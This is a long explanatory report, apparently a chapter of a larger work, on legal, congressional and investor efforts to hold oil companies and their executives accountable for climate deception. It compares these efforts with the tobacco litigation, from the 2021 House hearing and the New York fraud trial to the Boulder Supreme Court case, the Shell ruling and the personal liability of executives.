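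ExxonMobil sued Schneiderman and Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general, arguing that their investigations punished it for its opinions in violation of the First Amendment. A federal judge, Valerie Caproni, dismissed the case in 2018 and called the allegations of bad faith implausible. The company also sought evidence through a Texas state court from California officials who had sued oil companies. It accused the officials of working with private lawyers in a "corrupt enterprise", according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. A Texas appeals court ruled in 2020 that it had no jurisdiction over the officials.

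The countersuits had some success. In 2016 the Virgin Islands withdrew its subpoena, and ExxonMobil dropped its suit against the territory in return. The Securities and Exchange Commission closed its inquiry in 2018 without taking action. New York and Massachusetts, which had more money and staff than the Virgin Islands, continued investigating and eventually sued ExxonMobil.

### Congress tries to repeat 1994

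On 28 October 2021 the House Oversight Committee questioned oil executives under oath. Its Democratic chair, Carolyn Maloney, reminded them that seven tobacco executives had testified in the same room 27 years earlier. The witnesses were Darren Woods of ExxonMobil, Michael Wirth of Chevron, David Lawler of BP America, Gretchen Watkins of Shell's American subsidiary, and the heads of the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. Republicans invited a welder who had lost his job when President Biden cancelled an oil pipeline. The executives all appeared by video, so the hearing produced no photograph like the one of the tobacco executives with their right hands raised.

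Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the witnesses whether any of their executives had ever misled the American public, and urged them to admit it and stop supporting disinformation.

In their testimony, the executives accepted that climate change was real but denied that their companies had misled the public about it. Inside Climate News summed this up as "It Never Happened" in the headline of *Big Oil's Top Executives Strike a Common Theme in Testimony*. According to the transcript, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Fueling the Climate Crisis* (2022), Wirth said that fossil fuels contributed to climate change, but called any suggestion that Chevron had tried to mislead the public "simply wrong". Lawler and Watkins both said that their companies had publicly acknowledged the problem in the 1990s. Woods was more careful, attributing the link between greenhouse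 gases and climate change to the IPCC, which he said had concluded that they "can contribute" to it.

These answers were much safer than the tobacco executives' denials that nicotine was addictive, which leaked documents soon made look dishonest. Black's 1977 briefing could not embarrass Woods in the same way, because Woods agreed with Black that the risk was serious. Woods became chief executive in 2017, and the most damaging statements were Raymond's. DeSmog (2021), a website that investigates climate misinformation, reported that some observers thought the executives had "outmatched" Congress.

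Republicans objected to the inquiry. James Comer, the committee's senior Republican, said that demanding the companies' communications with government threatened their right to petition it, and that the witnesses had already supplied well over 100,000 pages. Maloney replied that these did not include the key internal documents. She ended the hearing by announcing subpoenas, according to the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna's *Oil companies face 'big tobacco moment' in Congress over their climate policies* (2021).

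The investigation stalled after Republicans won the House in 2022, much as Henry Waxman's tobacco investigation had after the 1994 election. Senate Democrats helped revive it, and staff from the two chambers published a joint report on 30 April 2024. The report drew on more than 4,500 previously unpublished subpoenaed documents, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Its most important claim, according to The Hill's *Senate, House Dems*, was that major oil companies had conceded internally that their public promises to cut emissions were incompatible with their business plans. If that is right, it fits the concealment model better than most of the earlier evidence, because only the companies knew their own plans.

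In May 2024 Jamie Raskin and Sheldon Whitehouse, the Democrats who led the investigation, asked the Justice Department to investigate the industry. The department brought no case before the administration changed in January 2025. That April President Trump directed the department to act against state climate lawsuits.

### What changed after the exposure?

Most of the admissions that oil executives made in 2021 predated the #ExxonKnew campaign. BP had accepted the scientific consensus in the late 1990s. ExxonMobil announced in 2008, under pressure from shareholders, that it would stop funding several groups that disputed climate science, and Woods testified that it had supported a price on carbon for more than a decade. A spokesman told Inside Climate News in 2015 that the risk of climate change "is real and warrants action". Tillerson still raised doubts that year, when he asked shareholders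 what would happen if "our models are lousy", so the exposure may have made executives more careful, but it did not produce the company's basic change of position.

ExxonMobil's public arguments had also been shifting from climate science to consumer demand. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) used software to compare the language of 180 company documents and found that the company publicly overemphasized climate "risk" and consumer "demand" for energy. Woods made a similar argument in 2021 when he told Congress that "all of us use and depend on today's energy system". Because that statement is true, this kind of argument is much harder to attack in court than a false claim about temperature.

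Lobbying seems to have changed least. Maloney's staff calculated that over the previous decade the four oil companies had devoted a tiny fraction of their lobbying to the climate policies they said they supported. Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist whom Greenpeace secretly filmed in 2021, described the company's support for a carbon tax as a "talking point". InfluenceMap, which tracks corporate lobbying, judged in 2023 that ExxonMobil was still working against the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty that Woods had told Congress the company supported.

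Exposing what oil executives knew mainly produced evidence that other people could use, though far less than exists for tobacco. Supran and Oreskes had 32 internal documents in 2017, and Congress later added several thousand. The tobacco archive runs to millions of pages. Tobacco researchers can use it to check whether a damaging memo was typical, which nobody outside the oil companies can yet do for oil.

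## Have lawsuits and investor campaigns changed what oil companies do?

Lawsuits and investor campaigns have so far changed little about what oil companies do. No American state or city has won damages from an oil company over climate change, and several companies have weakened or dropped their climate targets. Campaigners had two apparent breakthroughs on 26 May 2021, when a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% and ExxonMobil's shareholders elected directors nominated by a small dissident fund. An appeals court later overturned the order against Shell, and ExxonMobil now plans to produce far more oil and gas than it did before the vote.

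### New York's narrow fraud claim

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in October 2018 over what the company had told investors, not what it had told the public about climate science. The suit was the first climate fraud case to reach trial, and the state sought up to $1.6 billion, according to Cahill's *New York AG’s Martin Act Claims Fail in ExxonMobil Case* (2019).

ExxonMobil used two figures for the cost of carbon emissions. The "proxy cost", which it used to forecast world energy demand, represented all the policies that might lead people to buy less oil. The company told investors this figure would reach about $80 a ton in developed countries by 2040. The other figure, which was generally lower, estimated what a particular project would have to pay for its own emissions. In Alberta, Canada, planners based it on the province's existing law, which taxed only part of a project's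 emissions. The state argued that ExxonMobil had made its projects look safer than they were by leading investors to think it used the higher figure for both purposes.

The Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on its statements, so the state could skip two of the hardest parts of the concealment model. It still had to show that ExxonMobil had said something misleading and that a reasonable investor would have thought it important.

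Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's former chief executive, testified that the proxy cost captured the broad effect of climate policy on demand and prices, while local managers could use the figure that best fitted their project. He said Alberta's government did not want to put the oil sands out of business, because it needed the jobs and tax revenue. In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), Judge Barry Ostrager, who heard the case without a jury, found that every ExxonMobil employee who testified was truthful.

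The state could not find anyone who had been misled. Its first witness, Natasha Lamb of the investment firm Arjuna Capital, had pressed ExxonMobil to publish one of the disputed reports, and she testified that the company had acted in "good faith". An analyst at the bank Wells Fargo said he took about a year to read the reports and did not recall learning anything new from them. When another of the state's witnesses put the higher carbon cost into 27 of the company's internal models, the projects' average return was still 12.7%.

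The state also tried to use ExxonMobil's share price to prove its case. Its expert picked three dates on which news of an investigation or the state's own allegations came out. The shares fell by a statistically significant amount on only one of them, in January 2016, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California was investigating the company. That article was about climate science, not project costs. Investors may also sell shares in a company under investigation even if it has done nothing wrong.

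On the last day of the trial, the state dropped its two other fraud claims, which did require proof of intent and reliance. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York’s Climate-Change Accounting Case* called them the "most damning" of the four. Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil on the remaining two in December 2019. He said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change, because this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

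New York had chosen a claim with an easier legal test but weaker facts to support it. James Black's 1977 briefing and Lee Raymond's speeches were irrelevant to whether a 2014 report had confused investors about project costs. A narrow claim can work well if the statement was clearly false and clearly mattered to the buyer, but this statement was technical and concerned costs decades away. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil during the New York trial on a broader claim, accusing it of deceiving consumers as well as investors. The state's highest court let that case continue in 2022.

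### Nine years of arguing about the courtroom

Since 2017, states, cities and counties have filed more than two dozen suits accusing oil companies of misleading the public about climate change, and most of the suits seek damages. None had reached trial by September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case* (2026).

The parties spent most of that time arguing over whether the suits belonged in state or federal court, which could decide the outcome. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act had displaced claims over greenhouse gases under federal common law, which is law made by federal judges. If a climate suit is a federal claim, the plaintiff probably loses at once, while state-law claims, such as public nuisance, might survive. Oil companies therefore argued that any suit over worldwide emissions was federal by nature,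 even if the plaintiff sued under state law.

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, which sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018, went through the whole process:

1. The companies moved the case to federal court. A judge sent it back to state court, and they appealed.
2. In April 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal, as Columbia Law School (2026) recounts. Five years had gone by.
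3. Back in state court, the companies argued that federal law overrides state claims of this kind. Colorado's Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to two in May 2025.
4. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision.

The court had refused a similar appeal in Honolulu's case a year earlier, so Honolulu could pursue its suit in Hawaii's courts. More than a dozen courts had found the companies' argument flawed, according to Drilled, a climate news outlet. The companies had won some rulings too, including one in 2024 in which a Maryland judge dismissed Baltimore's suit.

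The justices heard Boulder's case on 5 October 2026. ExxonMobil's lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that the structure of the Constitution prevents a state from applying its own law to pollution from outside its borders. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text or precedent supported that. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that people often sue in their own state over harm that began in another. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on interstate pollution, according to Drugmand's *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (2026).

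Several justices also doubted that they could decide the case yet, because Colorado's courts have not finished with it. Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the other eight could split evenly, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. A decision should come before summer 2027, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026).

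The Trump administration supports the companies, arguing that the Clean Air Act bars suits like Boulder's. That position is awkward because in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been its basis for regulating them under the act.

Congress could end the suits whatever the court decides. Republicans introduced bills in September 2026 to protect fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits. Congress gave gun makers broad immunity in 2005 after cities sued them, and tobacco companies sought similar protection in their failed 1997 deal.

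### Who should pay for a warmer climate?

Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers." Kagan noted the resemblance to suits against tobacco and opioid makers. But Boulder wants money for damage from warming caused by emissions, which makes its deception case look like a pollution case and gives the companies their best argument that federal law applies. A state that asks only for penalties and an end to false advertising has less of this problem.

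Damages are also harder to calculate than they were for tobacco. A few companies sold nearly all the cigarettes that made a state's smokers ill. Greenhouse gases come from many sources and mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a wildfire to one company's petrol. In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede attributed about 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers, including about 3% to ExxonMobil and its predecessors.

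Suppose climate change has cost a county $100 million. A company's 3% share would be $3 million. But if the company's wrong was deception, it should arguably pay only for the extra emissions the deception caused. If honest advertising would have reduced those emissions by a tenth, the company would owe $300,000. These figures are invented, apart from the 3%, but every climate plaintiff needs some version of this calculation. The companies still have reason to worry, because some states' rules let a plaintiff collect the full amount from a single defendant.

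Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE in Germany for 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, about €17,000, because that was RWE's estimated share of industrial emissions. The court dismissed his claim in 2025 because it considered the flood risk to his house too low, but it accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle.

Oil companies can also blame their customers, who burn the fuel. Cigarette makers could do the same, but a smoker who quits doesn't need a substitute. A commuter in 1995 who believed the climate science still had to get to work, and probably had to drive. This makes it hard to argue that customers would have stopped buying fuel if the companies had told the truth. It is more plausible that honesty would have led to earlier climate laws, but a plaintiff who argues this has to show what legislators would have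 done.

Vermont and New York have tried to avoid these problems by legislating. In 2024 both passed laws that charge large fossil fuel producers for part of the cost of adapting to climate change, in proportion to their past emissions. Neither state has to prove that anyone lied. New York aims to collect $75 billion over 25 years. The Justice Department sued both states in 2025, and industry groups have challenged the laws too. A broad win for ExxonMobil in Boulder's case could endanger both laws, because they also charge companies for emissions outside the state.

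Even if the laws survive, they may not reduce fuel use much. The tobacco settlement reduced smoking mainly by raising cigarette prices, because the companies' payments depended on how much they sold. A bill for past emissions doesn't depend on future sales, so it gives an oil company little reason to raise prices. Producers might still pump less if they expected more states to bill them later for today's emissions.

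### The order against Shell

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, asked a court to make Shell cut its emissions, rather than seeking damages or trying to prove fraud. Under Dutch law, people and companies owe others an unwritten duty of care, and the district court in The Hague ruled in 2021 that this required Shell to cut emissions by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. The order also covered emissions from customers burning Shell's products, around 90% of the total, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those.

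Shell appealed, but it had to comply in the meantime. The ruling probably helped prompt the target Shell set in October 2021 of halving emissions from its own operations by 2030, compared with 2016. But a month earlier, Shell had agreed to sell its oilfields in the Permian Basin, in Texas, to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion. A sale like that lowers Shell's reported emissions even if the buyer pumps as much oil as Shell did.

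The appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found too little scientific consensus on the percentage reduction any one company should make. It also thought an order covering customers' emissions would not work, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel, and "[o]ther companies would then take over that trade" (The Hague Court of Appeal, *Hague court denies claim for reduction in Shell's CO2 emissions*, 2024).

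The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that judges choose between experts' figures every day, and that the district court had rejected the argument about competitors based on the economic evidence. The appeals court's reasoning is convincing for fuel that Shell merely resells, but less so for oil that Shell leaves in the ground, because competitors would probably replace only part of that oil, at a somewhat higher price. The court left open the possibility of a challenge to new oil and gas fields, according to Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*. In April 2026 Milieudefensie filed a second suit, over Shell's plans to produce more natural gas.

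The Dutch Supreme Court heard the first case in May 2026. Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that having a duty and knowing what it requires are "two sides of the same normative coin", according to Milieudefensie (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the ruling would come in early 2027, but Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) gives an expected date between April and September. Germany's highest civil court declined to take on this role in May 2026, when it ruled for BMW and Mercedes-Benz in similar cases.

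### What lawsuits do to share prices

If investors expect a lawsuit to be expensive, it can put pressure on a company before any court rules. Sato, Gostlow and Higham (2024), in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, examined 108 climate suits against companies listed in the United States and Europe between 2005 and 2021. They used an event study, the same method New York's expert used on ExxonMobil. It compares a share's return around the date of some news with the return that would normally be expected given how the rest of the market moved. The result for a single company is often just noise, but much of it averages out over hundreds of observations.

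| Event | Average change in share return |
|---|---|
| Filing or unfavourable ruling, all companies | −0.41% |
| Filing against a major fossil fuel or other carbon producer | −0.57% |
| Unfavourable ruling against such a producer | −1.50% |

The 2023 working paper by Sato, Gostlow and colleagues covers 98 companies and measures returns from the day before each event to the day after. Share prices rose 0.29% around favourable rulings, but the rise was not statistically significant. There was no significant effect before 2019, and the effect was larger when a case used a new legal argument or was the first in its country. The researchers estimate the average cost of an unfavourable ruling at $360 million, though the largest companies heavily influence that figure. A major lawsuit costs about $3 million to defend, so investors were evidently worried about more than legal fees.

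For a company worth $400 billion, a 0.57% fall is about $2.3 billion, but a change in the oil price can easily move the shares by more in a day. The fall reflects what investors expect a lawsuit to cost, which may have nothing to do with emissions, so a company could lose 1.5% of its value and carry on drilling. The study did not test whether the companies that lost value later changed their behaviour.

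### Selling the shares

Universities, churches and pension funds have promised to sell their fossil fuel shares, partly to make it more expensive for the companies to raise money. This is unlikely to work through the stock market, because other investors buy the shares.

If oil companies make up 3% of the stock market and investors with 5% of the money refuse to own them, everyone else must raise their oil holdings from 3% to about 3.16% of their portfolios. They will want a higher return for the extra risk. In a standard portfolio model, that extra return is the increase in their holding, times the variance of the difference between oil returns and other returns, times investors' risk aversion. If that difference has a standard deviation of 20% and risk aversion is 3, both ordinary assumptions, the extra return is 0.0016 × 0.04 × 3, or about 0.02 percentage points. An oil project that had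 to earn 10% would now have to earn 10.02%.

The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen did a more careful calculation with data on socially conscious funds and also concluded that the effect on the cost of capital was too small to affect companies' investment decisions. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that heavily polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing became more expensive, perhaps because cleaner methods take longer to pay off.

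Lending may be different, since a company that loses its bank can't always find another. Daniel Green and Boris Vallée found that when banks stopped lending to coal companies, those companies borrowed less and were more likely to close power plants. Divestment campaigns may also make an industry less respectable and so make regulation easier, as denormalisation did for tobacco, but this effect is much harder to measure. One drawback of divestment is that investors who sell their shares can no longer vote at shareholder meetings.

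### Three seats on ExxonMobil's board

In 2021, Engine No. 1, a new investment fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, nominated four candidates for the company's twelve-member board. Shareholders elected three of them after large investors, including BlackRock and several public pension funds, backed the fund.

The fund's argument was mostly about money. ExxonMobil had lost $22 billion in 2020, and Engine No. 1 said the company had spent too much on poor projects and had no plan for a world that might want less oil. Investors who didn't care about the climate could agree with that, which helps explain how such a small fund won. But it also left the new directors with no clear mandate to produce less oil if oil became profitable again.

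Oil became very profitable, particularly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In January 2022, ExxonMobil had announced that it aimed to eliminate net emissions from its own operations by 2050, a goal that excludes the fuel its customers burn. In October 2023, with the new directors on the board, it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. By December 2025, it planned to raise oil and gas production to the equivalent of 5.5 million barrels of oil a day by 2030, from about 3.7 million in 2021. It also cut its planned spending on low-carbon projects from $30 billion to $20 billion.

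ExxonMobil might have spent even less on low-carbon projects without the new directors. But the contest did not turn it away from oil, and the company has since become more aggressive towards shareholders who want it to change. In January 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital and Follow This, a Dutch group of activist shareholders, over their proposal that it cut emissions faster. An earlier proposal from Arjuna had led to one of the reports in the New York case. The two withdrew their new proposal, but ExxonMobil continued the lawsuit until Arjuna promised not to submit another one like it. The company is now challenging a European Union rule that would require it to help build underground storage for carbon dioxide, a technology it had promoted for years, as Duurzaamnieuws' *Waarom ExxonMobil de EU aanklaagt, en waarom juristen alarm slaan* (2026) reported in November.

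BP went much further than ExxonMobil, promising in 2020 to cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in 2023 and dropped it in February 2025, when it announced more spending on oil and gas and much less on renewable energy. BP's shares had done worse than its rivals', and Elliott Management, an investment fund known for forcing changes at underperforming companies, had been buying BP's shares. Elliott ended up with about 5% of the company and pushed for still deeper cuts to low-carbon spending.

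Shell weakened its targets in March 2024, while the Dutch order was still in force. It dropped a goal of cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells (emissions per unit of energy) by 45% by 2035, and loosened its 2030 goal from a 20% cut to between 15% and 20%. Large shareholders such as BlackRock and Norway's sovereign wealth fund had supported Shell's strategy, according to Follow This' *Shell avoids mandatory emission cuts, but responsibility to reduce emissions remains*.

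## When can an executive be made to answer personally?

Courts rarely hold an executive liable for what a company did. A claimant usually has to show that the executive took part in a particular wrong, not just that they were in charge at the time. No American court appears to have convicted a tobacco executive of deceiving the public about health. The main exceptions are food and drug law, under which managers can be punished for failing to prevent a violation, and the opioid lawsuits, in which the family that owned a drug company agreed to pay billions of dollars.

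### The perjury inquiry

After seven tobacco chief executives testified in April 1994, Marty Meehan, a Massachusetts congressman and former prosecutor, wrote Attorney General Janet Reno a memo on the crimes he thought they and their companies might have committed. Bergman and Zill report in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* that the Justice Department was unenthusiastic, but its procedures required a preliminary inquiry when a member of Congress asked for one.

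The prosecutors eventually gave up on perjury because it is hard to prove that someone lied about a belief. James Johnston's remark about the "classic definitions" of addiction raised another problem because the Supreme Court held in 1973 that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if it misleads. The best case was probably against Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, because Jeffrey Wigand, his former head of research, had testified that Sandefur lied to Congress. But Sandefur died in July 1996, according to the Roanoke Times' *Ex-Tobacco Executive Dies at 56* (1996).

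By then prosecutors were considering other crimes, including false statements to the government, conspiracy to defraud, and tax violations involving the Council for Tobacco Research, which the companies had funded with tax-deductible contributions. The inquiry grew into a task force of more than a dozen lawyers and about as many FBI agents.

Prosecutors got furthest with Brown & Williamson, which had used a genetically engineered tobacco with twice the normal amount of nicotine. A biotechnology company that helped develop the plant pleaded guilty to a minor charge and cooperated. Prosecutors then sent letters warning Brown & Williamson and several of its senior executives to expect an indictment. The letters concerned what the company had told the FDA about nicotine, partly in tape-recorded meetings. It is much easier to prove that a statement about whether a company has bred a plant is false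 than to prove the same of a statement about a belief.

Even so, the prosecutors never indicted Brown & Williamson or its executives. The five-year limit for charges over the April 1994 testimony expired in 1999, and several other deadlines passed that summer. On 22 September 1999, the day the government filed its civil racketeering suit, Reno closed the criminal investigation without charges, according to News On 6's *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* (1999). David Ogden, the head of the Civil Division, said at Reno's press conference that the civil lawyers would need a court order to see what the criminal investigators had gathered.

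An earlier inquiry in Brooklyn began in about 1992, after a federal judge found evidence that tobacco companies had used their lawyers to further a fraud. It became bogged down in the industry's papers. A person familiar with the case told Bergman and Zill that the investigators should have been "looking smaller, to prove that specific things are crimes", instead of going through a million documents to get the big picture. A large archive can show that a company deceived people for decades, but to convict a person, a prosecutor has to pick out one statement and prove what that person knew when making it.

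### What happened to the seven

By January 1998, none of the seven executives still held his post, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. No court or regulator had removed them, and there is no clear evidence that any of them lost his job because of the testimony. Ordinary business changes explain some of the departures. For example, American Tobacco's owner sold the company to Brown & Williamson's parent, and Andrew Tisch moved to a senior position at Loews, Lorillard's parent company, a conglomerate his family ran. William Campbell left the top job at Philip Morris USA in 1994 and later ran Citibank's consumer business.

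Their successors were slow to change the companies' position. Philip Morris did not say publicly that smoking is addictive until October 1999, almost five years after Campbell left the post.

Prosecutors had more success with smuggling. After Canada sharply raised its cigarette taxes, smugglers brought in untaxed cigarettes from the United States with help from people in the industry. A US Customs undercover operation led a regional manager at Brown & Williamson to plead guilty. In 1999 Leslie Thompson, a sales executive who had worked for an R.J. Reynolds affiliate, pleaded guilty to money laundering and received almost six years in prison. Two Canadian cigarette companies pleaded guilty in 2008 and paid C$300 million in fines. In a smuggling case, prosecutors can use invoices, shipping records and unpaid tax bills, and they don't have to prove what anyone thought about medical research.

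### The proposal to remove managers

During the 2005 racketeering trial, the government considered asking Judge Kessler to remove tobacco executives from their jobs. An appeals court had just ruled that she could not take the companies' past profits, so government lawyers needed remedies that would prevent future fraud. Max Bazerman, a Harvard Business School professor, recommended in his *Written Direct Examination of Max H. Bazerman, Ph.D* that the court consider removing senior management, changing how the companies paid and promoted managers, and making the companies hand their research to outside firms.

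Bazerman based this on research into biased judgement. In one experiment, researchers assigned each participant the role of plaintiff or defendant, then gave them all the same papers about a crash between a car and a motorcycle. The participants predicted how much a judge would award. The two sides' estimates differed by roughly a factor of two, although the participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Bazerman concluded that if a company rewards sales, even its most honest managers will misjudge whether their marketing is misleading.

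If incentives bias even honest people, new executives on the same bonus scheme will soon have the same bias, so Bazerman's argument supports changing managers' incentives more than replacing the managers. He partly allowed for this by recommending that the court make the changes together. He also doubted that the existing managers could carry out reforms, which is a separate reason to replace them. All of his conclusions assumed, on the government's instructions, that the companies were liable and that their misconduct was continuing.

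He proposed court-appointed monitors who could recommend removing managers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Witness Says Tobacco Firms Need Monitoring*. He did not ask Kessler to dismiss anyone herself. The government then proposed an investigations officer who could issue subpoenas, attend any board meeting and recommend removing any employee, according to Multinational Monitor.

The proposal caused a dispute inside the Justice Department. Sharon Eubanks, who led the trial team, later said that a supervisor had demanded the team drop its recommendations to remove executives, according to a press report quoted in Crooks and Liars' *the rule of law goes out the window* (2007). Bazerman said that department lawyers had pressed him to weaken this part of his testimony, but he had refused. An internal investigation cleared Robert McCallum, the political appointee supervising the case, of misconduct.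 Senator Tom Harkin complained in a statement that the investigators had ignored key questions (Vote Smart, *Harkin*).

Kessler's 2006 order imposed duties on the companies, including paying the government's legal costs, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. The order did not remove any executives. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit later upheld Kessler's refusal to grant additional remedies.

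The idea was plausible because in the 1980s a federal judge had used the same racketeering law to remove the leaders of a New Jersey Teamsters union branch controlled by organized crime. Judges can also bar people who commit securities fraud from running public companies. In 2018 Elon Musk agreed to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years to settle a securities fraud case over his tweets, but he remained chief executive.

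### The personal participation test

The law treats a company as separate from the people who run it, so executives aren't automatically liable when the company is. But an executive who personally defrauds someone is liable even when acting for the company. Courts apply the personal participation test, under which an officer is liable only for wrongs that he or she directed, authorised or took part in.

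Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, relied on this test in 25 lawsuits over harm to young people from Facebook and Instagram. The plaintiffs alleged that he ignored repeated warnings from employees that the platforms were unsafe for children, and chose not to share those warnings with the public. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims against him in two rulings in 2024, one on each of the plaintiffs' main theories, while their claims against Meta continued.

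The plaintiffs' first theory was that Zuckerberg had wronged them himself by keeping quiet. Silence counts as fraud only if the person had a duty to speak. They argued that Zuckerberg, whom they called "a household name", had this duty because he knew far more about the dangers than they did and had told the public only part of the story. His lawyers answered in Covington & Burling's *Reply in Support of Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a duty to disclose requires a contract or some other special relationship. If knowledge were enough, they argued, people could sue almost any well-informed employee. In April 2024 Rogers ruled that Zuckerberg's superior knowledge did not give him a personal duty to disclose the risks to each user.

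The plaintiffs would not have needed a special relationship if Zuckerberg had actively lied, but they had trouble finding a lie. Covington & Burling's *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss* (2023) argues that most of his statements, such as "we're really focused on, on safety, especially children's safety", were too vague to be false. His lawyers said his only concrete claim was that Meta did not allow children under 13 to sign up. That was Meta's policy, even though the company knew some children lied about their age. The lawyers also argued that no plaintiff claimed to have seen any of the statements, and that the First Amendment protected what he told Congress. If they were right about the First Amendment, a plaintiff might have trouble winning damages over testimony like that of the tobacco executives, however misleading it was.

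The plaintiffs then tried to hold Zuckerberg liable for his part in Meta's concealment, calling him the "guiding spirit" behind it. This avoided the question of whether he personally owed users a duty, but it required them to show what he had done. In November 2024 Rogers found that they had not given enough specifics, and that "control of corporate activity alone is insufficient", as KSL's *Meta's Zuckerberg not liable in lawsuits over social media harm to children* reports.

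An executive who ignores a warning may be negligent or callous, but he hasn't necessarily told anyone to hide it. An email ordering staff to bury a study would be much better evidence of concealment, as would a draft statement from which he had deleted a warning. Plaintiffs seldom have such documents when they sue, and a judge may dismiss the claims against the executive before they get them. This is less of a problem if the company is still a defendant, because discovery continues. *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* (Mekelburg, 2024) reports that Rogers wrote that discovery might yet reveal "more active participation and direction by Zuckerberg".

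The test gives executives a reason to avoid learning unpleasant details or putting instructions in writing. But without it, plaintiffs could name the chief executive in any lawsuit against a large company just to force a settlement, even if the executive had never heard of the decision that hurt them.

Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris would have been easier to sue than Zuckerberg because he specifically denied on television in 1971 that smoking in pregnancy was harmful, contradicting what his head of research had told him. A mother suing him would still have had to show that she believed him, that she smoked because of it, and that smoking had harmed her child.

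### When failing to prevent harm is a crime

American food and drug law is much harsher on executives. Under the responsible corporate officer rule, prosecutors can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the manager took part in the violation or even knew about it.

In the leading case, FDA inspectors in the early 1970s found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company's president, John Park, said he had left the warehouse's cleanliness to subordinates he trusted. But the FDA had written to him earlier about similar conditions in Philadelphia, so he had reason to know that his system wasn't working. A jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975. Park was fined $250, but a judge can jail an offender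 for up to a year. A manager can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Prosecutors used this rule in 2007 against three executives of Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue admitted that some employees had fraudulently marketed the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. Its president, top lawyer and former medical director pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, paid $34.5 million between them and received probation. The deception closely resembled the tobacco companies' denials about nicotine, but because it concerned a drug, prosecutors didn't need to prove what the executives knew.

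The rule applies only if a statute has already made the underlying conduct an offence. Congress did not bring cigarettes under the food and drug act until 2009, so prosecutors could not have used the rule for the 1994 testimony.

Consumer protection law lies in between. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can hold an individual liable for a company's deception if that person had the authority to control it and either knew about it or recklessly ignored it. Florida courts apply a similar rule to the state's deceptive-practices law, so the state can pursue Sam Altman more easily than the families could pursue Zuckerberg. An FTC order can also bind an executive at later companies. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, a 2023 FTC order required the company's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at any future company where he held a similar position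 and that collected data on more than 25,000 people.

### Oil company directors

Climate campaigners have tried to use both company law and criminal law against individuals. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 Shell shares, sued the company's 11 directors in London in February 2023. It used a derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, to argue that the directors were breaking their legal duties to Shell by mismanaging climate risk. Investors with more than 12 million shares supported the claim.

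A shareholder needs a judge's permission to pursue a claim like this in England. Mr Justice Trower refused it in May 2023, and again in July after a hearing. He said that directors of a large business have to balance many considerations, and that judges should not interfere unless no reasonable director could have made the decision. ClientEarth had not shown there was an accepted method for meeting climate targets that the directors had failed to follow. He also inferred from its tiny shareholding that it was really pursuing its own policy agenda.

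Even a victory would have done little to make the directors answer to the public, because they owed these duties to Shell. The claim was about whether they were protecting the company from climate change, not whether they had deceived anyone about it.

In May 2024 three campaign groups and eight people affected by climate disasters filed a criminal complaint in Paris against the directors and main shareholders of TotalEnergies, the French oil company. They named its chief executive, Patrick Pouyanné, and alleged involuntary manslaughter and endangering people's lives, among other crimes. Anyone can file such a complaint with a French prosecutor, who decides whether to investigate, so filing one does not establish guilt.

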